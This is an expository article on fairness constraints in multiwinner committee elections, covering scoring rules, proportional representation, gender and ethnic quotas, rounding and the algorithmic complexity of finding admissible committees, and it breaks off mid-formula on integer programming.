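# Fairness constraints on candidates' gender, ethnicity and other attributes in committee elections

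## How committees are elected and why the result can be unbalanced

A committee election, also called a multiwinner election, fills several seats at once. Countries elect parliaments this way, universities elect councils, and juries pick the finalists for a prize. The winners can differ sharply from the voters. For example, a council may consist almost entirely of men even though half of the voters and half of the candidates are women. A fairness constraint is a limit on the committee's make-up that the organisers set before the count, such as a requirement that at least four of ten members be women. Research on such constraints belongs to social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn individual preferences into one decision, and it builds on the theory of elections without constraints.

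### Ballots, rules and scores

The standard model has n voters, a list of candidates and a fixed number of seats k, called the committee size. On a ranked ballot, a voter orders all the candidates from best to worst, while on an approval ballot she marks as many candidates as she finds acceptable. Most of the rules in this literature use the ballots to give each possible committee a score, and elect the committee with the highest score. There are ten committees to compare with two seats and five candidates, and more than ten billion with ten seats and fifty candidates.

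*Multiwinner Voting*, a survey chapter by Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017), uses a small election that can tell the common rules apart. It has six voters, five candidates and two seats. Each voter ranks the candidates and approves as many from the top of her ranking as she likes.

| Voter | Ranking, best first | Approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c |
| 2 | e, a, b, d, c | a, e |
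| 3 | d, a, b, c, e | d |
| 4 | c, b, d, e, a | b, c, d |
| 5 | c, b, e, a, d | b, c |
| 6 | b, c, d, e, a | b |

Under the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), each voter gives one point to her first choice. Under Bloc, she gives one point to each of her k favourites, here her top two. Under k-Borda, she ranks all m candidates and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. Approval voting gives a candidate one point for each approval. Under all four rules, the k candidates with the most points win.

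| Candidate | SNTV | Bloc | k-Borda | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

SNTV elects c and one of the other four, who tie. Bloc elects b and either a or c. Both k-Borda and approval voting elect b and c. Such rules are used in practice. Lecture slides by Endriss (2017), *Multiwinner Voting Rules*, list SNTV for rectors of Brazilian public universities and Bloc for Irish bishops, both with three winners.

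All four scores are separable, which means that a committee's score is the sum of its members' points, and each member's points are the same whoever else is on the committee. Finding the winners then takes little more than sorting the candidates by points. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) calls Bloc only "weakly separable" because its points depend on k. With a third seat, every voter would have a third point to give. Once k is fixed, the distinction doesn't affect the count.

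Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each voter is represented by the committee member she ranks highest, and the committee's score is the sum of the Borda points that voters give to their representatives. For the committee of b and c, the six voters contribute 3, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 points, for a total of 19. For a and c, they contribute 4, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 21, the highest of the ten committees. Candidate b, the clear leader under k-Borda, gets no seat because five of the six voters rank a or c even higher.

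Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, uses approval ballots. Each voter adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first member she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If the committee is b and c, voters 1, 4 and 5 approve both members and add 1.5 points each, voter 6 adds 1, and voters 2 and 3 add nothing, for a total of 5.5. The committees {a, b} and {b, d} also score 5.5, so PAV leaves a three-way tie.

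Both of these scores are submodular, which means that the gain from adding a given candidate never increases as the committee grows. Under Chamberlin–Courant, for example, candidate b alone is worth 17 points. Adding b to a raises the score from 11 to 20, a gain of 9, and adding b to a and c raises it from 21 to 22, a gain of 1. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) calls a score f submodular if f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′) whenever the committee S is part of the committee S′ and x belongs to neither. Separable scores are the special case in which the two sides are always equal.

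The right kind of score depends on what the committee is for. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) gives an example with 100 voters and three seats, where 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Approval voting elects a, b and c, who have the most support, but 34 voters approve none of them. The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant counts the voters who approve at least one member, so it elects d, e and one of a, b and c, even though only one voter approves e. PAV elects d and two of a, b and c, which is close to the proportions in the electorate. The approval voting result may well be the best one for a shortlist of job applicants, but it is hard to defend for a parliament.

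Finding the best committee under Chamberlin–Courant or PAV, which both use submodular scores, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm is fast on every input, and most researchers believe that none exists, though Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that the question has been open since 1971. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and elections of moderate size are often manageable. Faliszewski and colleagues mention routine computations for several NP-hard rules with 200 candidates and 200 voters.

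For larger elections, one can use a fast algorithm that finds a good committee but not necessarily the best one. The algorithm's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible score that it is guaranteed to reach on any input. A greedy algorithm, which fills the seats one by one and each time takes the candidate who raises the score most, has a ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, for both Chamberlin–Courant and PAV. It often does better. In the six-voter election under Chamberlin–Courant, it picks b and then a, for 20 points out of a possible 21, or 95 percent. However, the best committee has c instead of b, so c might reasonably object to the result.

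### Splits and sweeps

Suppose a town of 100 voters with two ethnic communities elects a committee of three. Sixty voters want members from the larger community, which has five candidates, and they like all five equally. The other forty want members from the smaller community, which has three candidates.

Under SNTV, the sixty votes are spread over five candidates, who get 12 each. The forty votes are spread over three, who get at least 13 each, so the smaller community takes every seat. This is vote splitting, in which a large group of similar candidates divides its support and each of them falls behind. It can also happen under Bloc. If the sixty voters spread their 180 votes evenly, each of their candidates gets 36, while the other three get 40 each. If two of the five withdrew, the remaining three would get 60 votes each and the larger community would take every seat, even though no voter's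 opinion had changed.

Approval ballots remove the splitting, since a voter can support all five candidates at once. But each of the five then has 60 approvals and each of the other three has 40, so a three-fifths majority fills the whole committee. A much smaller majority would be enough. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 51 percent of the voters approve the same k candidates and the other 49 percent get none of theirs. Single-member districts can produce the same outcome if the split is 51 to 49 in every district. Elkind and colleagues prove that under Bloc, whenever more than half of the voters rank the same k candidates above all others, those k candidates are the only possible winners.

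PAV avoids both results in this town. If every voter approves all the candidates from the community she favours, a committee of two members from the larger community and one from the smaller scores 60 × 1.5 + 40 = 130. A committee of three from the larger community scores 110, and a committee of one from the larger and two from the smaller scores 120.

A proportional rule does not guarantee a mixed committee. PAV produced one in the town only because the voters divided along ethnic lines. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2018) warn in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* that rules which maximise a score can under-represent or over-represent a gender or an ethnicity, and they found such bias in simulations.

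### Represented voters and mixed committees

A committee can represent the voters' opinions without being mixed by gender, ethnicity or some other attribute, and vice versa.

A common minimum standard for the first is justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues introduced for approval ballots. With n voters and k seats, n/k voters are enough to "deserve" one seat. The standard therefore requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a member of the committee. In the town, n/k is 33⅓. The forty voters of the smaller community approve several of the same candidates, so the sweep under approval voting violates the standard by leaving all forty without an approved member.

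A committee that meets this condition always exists and can be found quickly. A simple method elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside the ballots of everyone who approves her, and repeats this with the remaining ballots until k candidates are elected. Suppose that n/k voters approve a common candidate but none of them approves anyone elected. Their ballots were never set aside, so their candidate had at least n/k approvals in every round. Each winner had at least as many, so each round removed at least n/k ballots. The k rounds therefore removed all n ballots, including those of these voters, which is a contradiction.

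Approval voting can fail the standard whenever there are three or more seats, but PAV's fractions ensure that it never does. A member is worth the number of points the committee would lose without them. A voter who approves j members adds 1/j to the worth of each, or 1 in total. If n/k voters all approved the same candidate but none of the committee's members, the k members would be worth at most n − n/k in total, so the weakest would be worth less than n/k. Replacing that member with the candidate would gain at least n/k points and lose fewer than n/k, so the committee could not have had the highest score.

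Still, the standard is weak. Aziz and colleagues describe an election with 100 voters and three seats, in which 98 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. The committee of a, c and d meets the standard, though it gives the 98 voters only one of the three seats. Their stronger version, extended justified representation, requires that in any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ or more candidates, at least one voter approves at least ℓ committee members. PAV satisfies this version too.

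None of this takes the candidates' gender or other attributes into account. For example, suppose 90 voters are split into three political camps of 30 and elect a committee of three. Each camp has one male and one female candidate. All 30 voters in a camp approve its man, and 15 of them also approve its woman. PAV elects the three men with 90 points, and every committee that includes a woman scores less. This committee represents the voters about as well as possible, since each of them has an approved member, but its gender balance is as bad as possible. No woman is elected, although half of the candidates are women and half of the voters approve one.

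Conversely, a committee can be balanced by gender but leave many voters unrepresented. If 51 of 100 voters approve two women and two men, and the other 49 approve two different women and two different men, approval voting for four seats elects the first slate. The committee has equal numbers of women and men, but 49 voters have nobody on it, almost twice the 25 needed to deserve a seat under justified representation.

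Some of the confusion arises because "diversity" has two senses. In Faliszewski and colleagues' survey, a diverse committee is one in which as many voters as possible find a member they like, much as a city spreads out its fire stations so that every district has one nearby. A footnote treats protecting minorities among the candidates as a separate requirement. *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections* (Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik, 2026) uses the word to mean the spread of the candidates' own labels.

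The scores in this section depend only on the ballots. If we swap the labels "man" and "woman" in the example of the three camps and leave every ballot as it was, PAV elects the same three people, who are now all women. No rule of this kind can guarantee a mix of attributes, because it would have to elect different people from identical ballots. Bredereck and colleagues therefore use a score in their model to measure how good a committee is, and a separate yes-or-no test for whether its mix of attributes is acceptable.

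## Turning a demand for balance into numbers

The test usually comes down to counting. Celis and colleagues and Bredereck and colleagues worked independently of each other and presented nearly the same model in 2018. The organisers name some groups of candidates P₁, P₂, …, Pₚ, for example all the women or all the candidates under 35. For each group Pᵢ they set a lower bound ℓᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. A committee S of size k is admissible if

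ℓᵢ ≤ |S ∩ Pᵢ| ≤ uᵢ for every group Pᵢ,

where |S ∩ Pᵢ| is the number of committee members who belong to the group. The admissible committee with the highest score wins.

Each bound is a quota. Organisers who only want a minimum can set uᵢ so high that it has no effect, and those who only want a maximum can set ℓᵢ to zero. If every candidate belongs to exactly one of two groups, a minimum for one group also sets a maximum for the other. For example, requiring at least four women on a committee of ten allows at most six men. *Combining diversity and excellence in multiwinner elections* uses only minimums, one for each group.

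The bounds don't depend on the ballots, so the voting rule keeps some of its properties. For example, if the score adds up points voter by voter and the same committee wins in each half of the electorate under the same bounds, that committee also wins in the whole electorate. However, the model only works for rules that score committees. The single transferable vote, which elects and eliminates candidates in rounds and passes votes on to each voter's next choice, does not, and Celis and colleagues left open how to add constraints to it.

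### Where the numbers come from

Suppose 80 candidates stand for a council of 20 seats. Of the 1,000 voters, 100 belong to an ethnic minority and 900 to the majority. Twelve of the candidates come from the minority and 68 from the majority. There are at least four ways to work out how many seats each group should have.

| Reference point | Seats for group i | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
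| Share of voters | k × nᵢ / n | 2 | 18 |
| Share of candidates | k × cᵢ / m | 3 | 17 |
| Square root of voters | k × √nᵢ / (√n₁ + … + √nₚ) | 5 | 15 |
| Parity | k / p | 10 | 10 |

Here nᵢ of the n voters and cᵢ of the m candidates belong to group i, and p is the number of groups.

A group's share of the voters can mean the share who belong to the group, as in the table, or the share who prefer candidates from it. Celis and colleagues give a formula for each. The two counts agree if minority voters all prefer minority candidates and nobody else does. If another 50 voters from the majority also prefer minority candidates, the minority gets three seats under the second count instead of two. Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, suggest asking each voter which gender, age group and so on she would like a member to have, and using the totals as targets. If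 13 of 20 voters ask for a young member and 7 for a senior one, 65 percent of the seats should go to young people. The alternative is to set the targets without asking the voters, for instance by law.

A group's share of the candidates is a common benchmark in hiring, where the people chosen are compared with the people who applied. This share depends on who stands. If only 4 of the 80 candidates came from the minority, the minority's target would fall from three seats to one, even if so few stood because parties had discouraged them.

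The square-root rule, which goes back to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on voting, favours small groups. In the council, the majority has nine times as many voters as the minority but gets only three times as many seats. The minority gets one seat for every 20 voters, compared with one for every 60 in the majority. Celis and colleagues use the formula only to set a minimum, so the minority could win more than five seats if the ballots favoured its candidates.

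Parity ignores the size of the groups. It's most common for gender, where the choice of formula makes little difference. If 500 of the voters were women and 500 were men, the share of voters, the square-root rule and parity would all give ten seats to each. Only a formula based on the share of candidates could give a different split. For an ethnic minority of one in ten, the results range from two seats to ten, and choosing between them is a political question.

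### Rounding and ranges

The council's numbers come out whole because I chose them to.

With 15 seats instead of 20, someone has to decide which way to round the minority's target, which would be 1.5 seats by its share of voters, 2.25 by its share of candidates, 3.75 by the square-root rule and 7.5 by parity.

Rounding can matter a lot on a small committee. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022), on the boards of listed companies, sets an objective of 40 percent for non-executive directors of the underrepresented sex, and its annex lists the corresponding whole numbers for different board sizes. A board of four needs only one such director (25 percent), a board of seven needs three (42.9 percent), and a board of eight also needs three (37.5 percent).

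With more than two groups, rounding each target to the nearest whole number may give the wrong total. Lang and Skowron describe a university department that wants a recruiting committee with 55 percent of its members from research area A, 25 percent from B and 20 percent from C. For three seats, the targets are 1.65, 0.75 and 0.60. These round to 2, 1 and 1, which is one seat too many. The largest-remainder method, also known as Hamilton's method, avoids this. It first gives each group the whole part of its target, here 1, 0 and 0, and then gives the remaining seats to the groups with the largest fractions left over. Area B gets a seat for its 0.75 and area A for its 0.65, so the result is 2, 1 and 0.

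Fixed numbers can also contradict each other once there are several attributes. The same department wants equal numbers of women and men, 30 percent junior members and 30 percent local ones. For four seats, the largest-remainder method asks for two women and two men, two members from area A and one each from B and C, one junior and three seniors, and one local and three external members. No committee from the department's pool of ten people meets all of these targets:

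- Both candidates from area C are junior, so whichever of them is chosen takes the only junior seat, and the other three members must be senior.
- The senior candidates from area A are all men, so the two women must be the members from B and C.
- The only woman from C is local, so both members from A must be external. But only one senior candidate from A is external.

The local target was 1.2 members before rounding. If the department accepts either one or two local members, a committee that meets all the other targets becomes admissible.

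This is the main reason to use a range instead of a fixed number. The simplest range runs from the target rounded down to the target rounded up. The minority would get one or two seats on the 15-seat council if the target is based on its share of voters. Another option is to choose a tolerance around the target. On the 20-seat council, where the minority makes up 10 percent of voters, a tolerance of five percentage points gives a range of one to three seats.

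Setting a range instead of a fixed number of seats can also raise the committee's score. Celis and colleagues illustrate this with 20 seats and the same split of 100 and 900 voters. They use an artificial scoring rule, unlike any real one, that gives a committee 100 points if it has exactly three minority members and none otherwise. The committee scores zero if the minority's seats are fixed at two, its share of voters, or at five, under the square-root rule. Requiring at least two minority members and at least 15 majority members leaves the minority two to five seats, so the committee can have three minority members and score 100. Widening a range can never lower the best possible score, because every committee that was allowed before still is. However, if most ballots favour majority candidates, a range of two to five will often produce only the minimum of two minority members.

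Bredereck and colleagues also allow rules with gaps, in which the organisers list each permitted number. Their example requires an even number of junior researchers, which might make sense at a conference where juniors share twin rooms. A university could permit either no student members or at least two, so that no student is the only one on the committee. Ranges are enough for most practical purposes, and gaps can make an admissible committee much harder to find.

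### Candidates who belong to several groups

The simplest case is a single attribute where each candidate belongs to only one group, such as junior or senior. The groups' minimums then can't add up to more than the committee size k, and their maximums can't add up to less than k.

One group can also contain another. Every candidate from Germany is also a candidate from Europe, so a quota for Germany affects the quota for Europe. If the organisers want at least one member each from Germany, France, Italy and Poland, they can't also limit Europe to three seats. They can easily spot these conflicts by starting with the smallest groups and adding up their minimums.

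Two or more independent attributes are harder to handle. A candidate can be a woman or a man and also junior or senior, in any combination, so neither attribute's groups fit inside the other's. Each committee member counts towards one quota for gender and another for seniority. The model of Celis and colleagues allows groups to overlap in any way, even within one attribute, as fields of study do when applicants have two majors.

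Some reasonable demands can't be expressed as separate bounds for each group. Bredereck and colleagues mention a research meeting whose participants should come from at least ten countries. The organisers don't mind which ten, so they can't set a minimum for any particular country. But without minimums, bounds on individual countries can't stop most of them from being absent at once.

### When both totals balance

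Celis and colleagues give an example with two independent attributes, gender and ethnicity. There are 200 voters, eight candidates and four seats.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | c1, c2 | c5, c6 |
| Women | c3, c4 | c7, c8 |

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | c1, c3, c4, c2, c5, c6, c7, c8 |
| 51–100 | c2, c4, c3, c1, c5, c6, c7, c8 |
| 101–150 | c5, c7, c8, c6, c1, c2, c3, c4 |
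| 151–200 | c6, c8, c7, c5, c1, c2, c3, c4 |

The rule is Chamberlin–Courant, so each voter gives between 0 and 7 points to her favourite member of the committee. Without constraints, the winners are c1, c2, c5 and c6. Every voter gets her first choice, so the score is 200 × 7 = 1,400. The committee has two white and two Black members, but all four are men.

Suppose the organisers require exactly two women, two men, two white members and two Black members. These are marginal quotas, because each concerns a single attribute. Of the 70 possible committees, 18 meet them. Each block of 50 voters has a different man as its first choice, so with only two men on the committee, at least 100 voters get their second choice or worse. The score therefore can't exceed 100 × 7 + 100 × 6 = 1,300. The committee of c1, c4, c5 and c8 reaches this limit, with one white man, one white woman, one Black man and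 one Black woman.

The committee of c1, c2, c7 and c8 also scores 1,300, because voters 1 to 100 get their first choice and voters 101 to 200 their second. It too has two women and two men, and two white and two Black members, but both men are white and both women are Black.

| | c1, c4, c5, c8 | c1, c2, c7, c8 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1 | 2 |
| White women | 1 | 0 |
| Black men | 1 | 0 |
| Black women | 1 | 2 |

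Six committees score 1,300. Four have one member from each combination, and the other two have members from only two of the four combinations. Neither the score nor the quotas give any reason to prefer the first kind. Marginal quotas fix the row and column totals of a table like the candidate table above, but not the numbers inside it.

When quotas are only minimums, one person can count toward several of them. If a committee of ten needs at least four women and four young members, four young women are enough, and the other six members can all be older men. Something similar may happen in parliaments. *Hierarchies of Representation* (2021), which uses data from 146 countries, found that combined gender and youth quotas tend to shift seats among women and young people and do little to challenge the dominance of middle-aged men. Most countries already had policies for women, minorities or both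 when *Intersectionality, Quotas, and Minority Women's Political Representation Worldwide* (Hughes, 2011) provided the first worldwide analysis of how gender and minority quotas affect the election of minority women.

### Quotas on combinations

A joint quota sets a bound on the number of committee members with a combination of attributes, such as Black women. The candidates with a given combination are another group Pᵢ, so a joint quota needs no new mathematics. In the example, requiring at least one member from each of the four combinations would rule out c1, c2, c7 and c8 and leave four committees with 1,300 points, so it would not lower the highest score any further. A joint quota can also be a maximum. A conference that wants any economists it invites to be senior can set the maximum for junior economists to zero.

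Joint quotas are older than the 2018 model. In *Constrained Approval Voting*, Brams (1990) designed a board election for an unnamed professional association. Some of its members thought the board over-represented certain kinds of member. Each member belonged to a region and a specialty, and the association cared about the combination of the two. Brams's illustration has two regions, three specialties and six open seats. Each combination's target is its share of the membership multiplied by six.

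| | Specialty X | Specialty Y | Specialty Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 3.60 |
| Region B | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Total | 2.88 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 6.00 |

Brams narrowed the possible boards in three steps. First, each region and each specialty must get at least its total target rounded down, so region A gets at least three seats and specialty X at least two. Of the ways to divide the six seats among the six combinations, 65 meet these minimums. Second, no region or specialty may get more than its target rounded up, which leaves 35. These two steps use only marginal quotas. The third step adds joint quotas, which require each combination to get its own target rounded down or up. Ten divisions remain, and all of them give at least one seat each to AX, AZ and BX.

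Voters then cast approval ballots, on which they can mark candidates from any region or specialty. The winning board is the one with the most total approvals among those that fit a permitted division. Voters choose the people and, within limits, how many come from each combination of region and specialty. Brams considered permitting either the 35 divisions or the ten acceptable ones. The list of 35 gives voters more say, while the list of ten keeps every combination within one seat of its target.

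He could have allowed only one division of the seats by applying the largest-remainder method to both the combinations and the totals. The results agree in the table above, but a small change in the membership figures can make the seats for region A's combinations add up to three while the method gives the region as a whole four. With ranges, a solution always exists for two attributes, but not always for three or more.

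The association's terms of office overlapped, so the targets also had to account for the board members who were staying on. If half of the board was up for election, and a combination with 16 percent of the membership held 24 percent of the continuing seats, its target for the new seats would be 8 percent, which would bring its share of the whole board to 16 percent.

The association turned the system down. Most of the reform committee felt that dividing members into categories went against the idea of a single, united association. The association kept its old method, in which a nominating committee tried to balance the board through its choice of candidates. If one kind of member was already over-represented, the nominating committee might put forward little-known candidates of that kind. Brams's system would have made this unnecessary, but there was no crisis at the time, and the old method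 had worked fairly well. In the same year, Richard Potthoff showed how to use linear programming to find the winners of an election under Brams's system.

The larger obstacle to joint quotas is their number, because each combination of attribute values needs its own quota. With two genders, five age bands, four levels of education, three income bands and ten regions, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 1,200 combinations, compared with 2 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 10 = 24 groups for marginal quotas. Lang and Skowron think Brams's approach becomes impractical beyond two or three attributes.

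Citizens' assemblies, panels of residents that organisers select by lot from a pool of volunteers to discuss public policy, face the same problem. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 marginal quotas, often ranges such as 20 to 23 graduates among 100 members. One panel in its data has 24 seats and five attributes with 11 values between them. If every attribute has at least two values, four have two and one has three, which makes 48 combinations, twice the number of seats. Most combinations would then have a target below one seat, and rounding would decide whether they got anyone. The paper adds that organisers often don't know what share of the population has a particular combination. Even marginal quotas have limits because, as *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points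 out, organisers can only ask volunteers so many questions.

Organisers can set joint quotas for a few combinations of attributes and marginal quotas for the other attributes. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, object that other combinations can still go unrepresented. For example, a joint quota on gender and race with a separate quota on income doesn't guarantee a seat for Black women with high incomes. This approach also requires someone to decide which combinations matter most.

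A lottery makes the gap less serious. De Azevedo and Gölz draw a panel at random from all those that meet the marginal quotas, and in 39 real cases their panels contained more distinct combinations than panels from two widely used methods that try to equalise the volunteers' chances. In the example with eight candidates, a random draw from the 18 admissible committees has a one in nine chance of producing a committee with only two combinations. In an election, the ballots determine which committee wins. If voters 101 to 150 swapped c5 and c7 in their rankings, and voters 151 to 200 swapped c6 and c8, the committee of c1, c2, c7 and c8 would give every voter her first choice and win outright with 1,400 points. The marginal quotas would not change this result, because the committee already meets them all, and it would still have no white women and no Black men.

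## Finding the best committee that meets the constraints

Once the organisers have set the quotas, they need to know whether any admissible committee exists and, if so, which one has the highest score. Finding the best admissible committee is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because an algorithm that always finds the best one also shows whether there is one.

### Whether an admissible committee exists

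If the groups are disjoint or nested, a short calculation shows whether any committee meets the constraints. Bredereck and colleagues start with the smallest groups and work out the fewest and the most members that each can supply. Suppose a committee must have one or two German members and may have one French member, and no other Europeans are standing. The committee can then have one to three Europeans. If it must also have at least two Europeans, the range narrows to two or three. They repeat this for larger groups, up to the full list of candidates, and an admissible committee exists if the committee size k falls within the final range. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates and groups.

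Constraints on two independent attributes, such as gender and seniority, require a slower method. Its running time grows at most in proportion to k² × m³ × the number of groups, where k is the number of seats and m the number of candidates. With ten seats, 100 candidates and five groups, that is about 500 million steps, which take a computer a few seconds.

A third attribute makes the problem much harder. Suppose four people stand for two seats, and the organisers want one woman and one man, one junior and one senior member, and one local and one external member.

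| Candidate | Gender | Seniority | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | woman | junior | local |
| b | man | senior | local |
| c | man | junior | external |
| d | woman | senior | external |

Every possible pair of candidates fails because it balances exactly two of the three attributes. Candidates a and b are both local, a and c are both junior, a and d are both women, b and c are both men, b and d are both senior, and c and d are both external.

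It's easy to check six committees by hand. For large elections, Bredereck and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard. They show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve three-dimensional matching, a puzzle that is known to be NP-hard. The puzzle has three lists of n items each and a collection of triples, each made up of one item from each list. The task is to decide whether some n of the triples cover every item exactly once. The puzzle becomes an election as follows:

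1. Each item becomes a group with a minimum and a maximum of one.
2. Each triple becomes a candidate who belongs to the groups of its three items.
3. The committee size is n.

A set of n triples covers every item exactly once if and only if the corresponding n candidates form an admissible committee, with exactly one member of each group. The election with four candidates is the same puzzle with two items in each list, and it has no solution.

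In this proof, each attribute has as many values as the committee has seats, so a committee of 100 would have 300 groups. Real elections usually have far fewer, which makes another approach possible. *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (2026) sorts the candidates by their combination of groups and asks only how many to take from each combination. If c_P is the number taken from combination P and n_P is the number available, the task is to find whole numbers that satisfy

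0 ≤ c_P ≤ n_P for every combination, Σ c_P = k, and ℓⱼ ≤ Σ c_P ≤ uⱼ for every group j,

where the last sum covers the combinations that include group j. With two genders, three age bands and four regions, there are 24 unknown numbers, whether 100 people are standing or 10,000. The time needed rises very steeply with the number of groups but only moderately with the number of candidates.

Citizens' assemblies face the same difficulty when members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of alternates would restore the quotas. This result concerns the worst case, and de Azevedo and Gölz drew admissible panels in all of their real cases.

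Celis and colleagues prove that when candidates can belong to three groups, deciding whether any committee meets the quotas is NP-hard even if all the quotas are minimums or all are maximums. In general, it is also NP-hard to distinguish elections where some committee meets the quotas from those where every committee would break at least one maximum even if all the maximums were doubled. If quotas can have gaps, two attributes are enough to make deciding whether any committee meets them NP-hard. For example, a committee might need exactly one member from each region and either three members or none from each department.

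Organisers can avoid the problem by choosing quotas that some committee is certain to meet. With one or two attributes, they can base each group's target on its share of the candidates and accept the target rounded down or up. If every candidate gets the same fraction of a seat, k/m, each group has exactly its target. With two attributes, one can always round these fractions to whole seats so that each group's total is its target rounded down or up. This can fail with three attributes. In the example above, half a seat for each of the four candidates balances gender, seniority and residence, but no pair of candidates does. The argument also fails for targets based on shares of the voters, since too few candidates from a group may be standing.

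For larger numbers of attributes, Celis and colleagues show that an admissible committee must exist if each group's range extends far enough above and below its share of the candidates, because a random committee is then very likely to be admissible. With p groups, their condition requires the number of seats k to exceed 100 × ln p and the margin on each side to be at least √(3 ln p / k). With nine groups, the committee needs at least 220 seats, and the margin at that size is 17 percentage points. A margin of five points would require 2,637 seats. An admissible committee may well exist at smaller sizes, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

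A more useful condition for small committees applies when all the quotas are minimums. If the minimums add up to no more than k and each group has enough candidates, the organisers can fill the minimums one after another and give any remaining seats to anyone. With enough candidates in each group, a committee of ten can therefore always include at least four women and four young members. If it also needs three members of an ethnic minority, the minimums add up to eleven and the guarantee no longer applies. A suitable committee may still exist, because a young woman from the minority counts towards all three minimums.

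### Separable scores

When each candidate has a fixed number of points and the groups are nested, a greedy algorithm finds the best committee. It fills one seat at a time, choosing the candidate with the most points whose selection still allows the full committee to meet the constraints.

Suppose a committee of four may have at most two members from Europe and must have at least one from Germany.

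| Candidate | Country | Points |
|---|---|---|
| a | France | 90 |
| b | Italy | 80 |
| c | Brazil | 70 |
| d | France | 60 |
| e | Germany | 50 |
| f | Kenya | 40 |
| g | Germany | 30 |
| h | Japan | 20 |

Without constraints, a, b, c and d win with 300 points. With them, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It elects a, which leaves one European seat for a German.
2. It passes over b, because a and b would fill both European seats and neither is German. It elects c instead.
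3. It passes over d for the same reason and elects e, who meets the German quota and takes the last European seat.
4. It elects f.

The committee of a, c, e and f has 250 points. A greedy algorithm that checked only the maximums would have elected a and b first and could not have met the German quota afterwards.

The check at each step is also quick. For disjoint groups, *Fair Submodular Cover* (2024) states it as a formula. Provided that some admissible committee exists, a partial committee S can be completed if no group exceeds its maximum and

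Σ max(|S ∩ Pᵢ|, ℓᵢ) ≤ k.

For each group, the sum includes the number of seats it already holds or its minimum, whichever is greater. For nested groups, one can apply the same count from the smallest group upwards. With a and b on the committee, Germany still needs one seat, which would give Europe three seats, one more than its maximum.

The algorithm is optimal because the sets of candidates that can be completed to a committee meeting the constraints form a matroid. A matroid is a family of sets with two main properties. Every subset of a set in the family is also in the family, and if S and T are in the family and S is larger, then T can be extended by some element of S not already in T to give another set in the family.

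This is enough to guarantee that the greedy committee has the highest total. When each committee's members are ranked by points, every member of the greedy committee has at least as many points as the member with the same rank on any other admissible committee. If another committee's third-ranked member had more points than the greedy committee's, one of that committee's top three could have joined the greedy algorithm's first two choices, because the three form a larger set than the two. That candidate would have more points than the algorithm's third choice, which is impossible because the algorithm always takes the best candidate available. The same argument works for every rank.

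With two independent attributes, the greedy algorithm can elect a committee that scores far below the best one. Suppose two seats must go to one woman and one man, one of them junior and one senior. The candidates are a senior man with 10 points, a senior woman with 9, a junior man with 9 and a junior woman with 1. The greedy algorithm elects the senior man and then has to elect the junior woman, for a total of 11. The senior woman and the junior man would total 18. The matroid property fails here because neither of them can join the senior man on the committee.

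However, the gender quotas give one matroid and the seniority quotas give another, and the committee has to fit both. Bredereck and colleagues therefore use Jack Edmonds's matroid intersection method, which also enlarges the committee by one member at a time but can replace existing members as it does so. Starting from the senior man, it could add the junior woman and gain 1 point. Or it could add the senior woman and replace the senior man with the junior man to keep seniority balanced. This gains 9 − 10 + 9 = 8 points, so the algorithm chooses it and reaches a total of 18.

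Celis and colleagues solve a similar problem by matching. They draw each group as a point and each candidate as a line between her two groups. A committee that meets the constraints is then a set of k lines in which the number of lines at each point is within that group's quota, and fast algorithms for finding the best such set already exist. Celis and colleagues state the result for SNTV, but the proof only requires each candidate to have a fixed score, so it applies to any separable score.

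Matching allows at most two groups per candidate, but the groups don't have to divide into two attributes. For example, it can handle students with two majors each, in any combination of subjects. Matroid intersection lets a candidate belong to more than two groups, as long as the groups form two nested families, such as Berlin, Germany and Europe in one family and women in the other.

For three or more attributes, the usual tool is integer programming. Each candidate c gets a variable x_c, which is 1 if she is elected and 0 if not, and w_c stands for her points. The problem is to maximise

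Σ w_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c = k and ℓᵢ ≤ Σ x_c ≤ uᵢ for every group Pᵢ,

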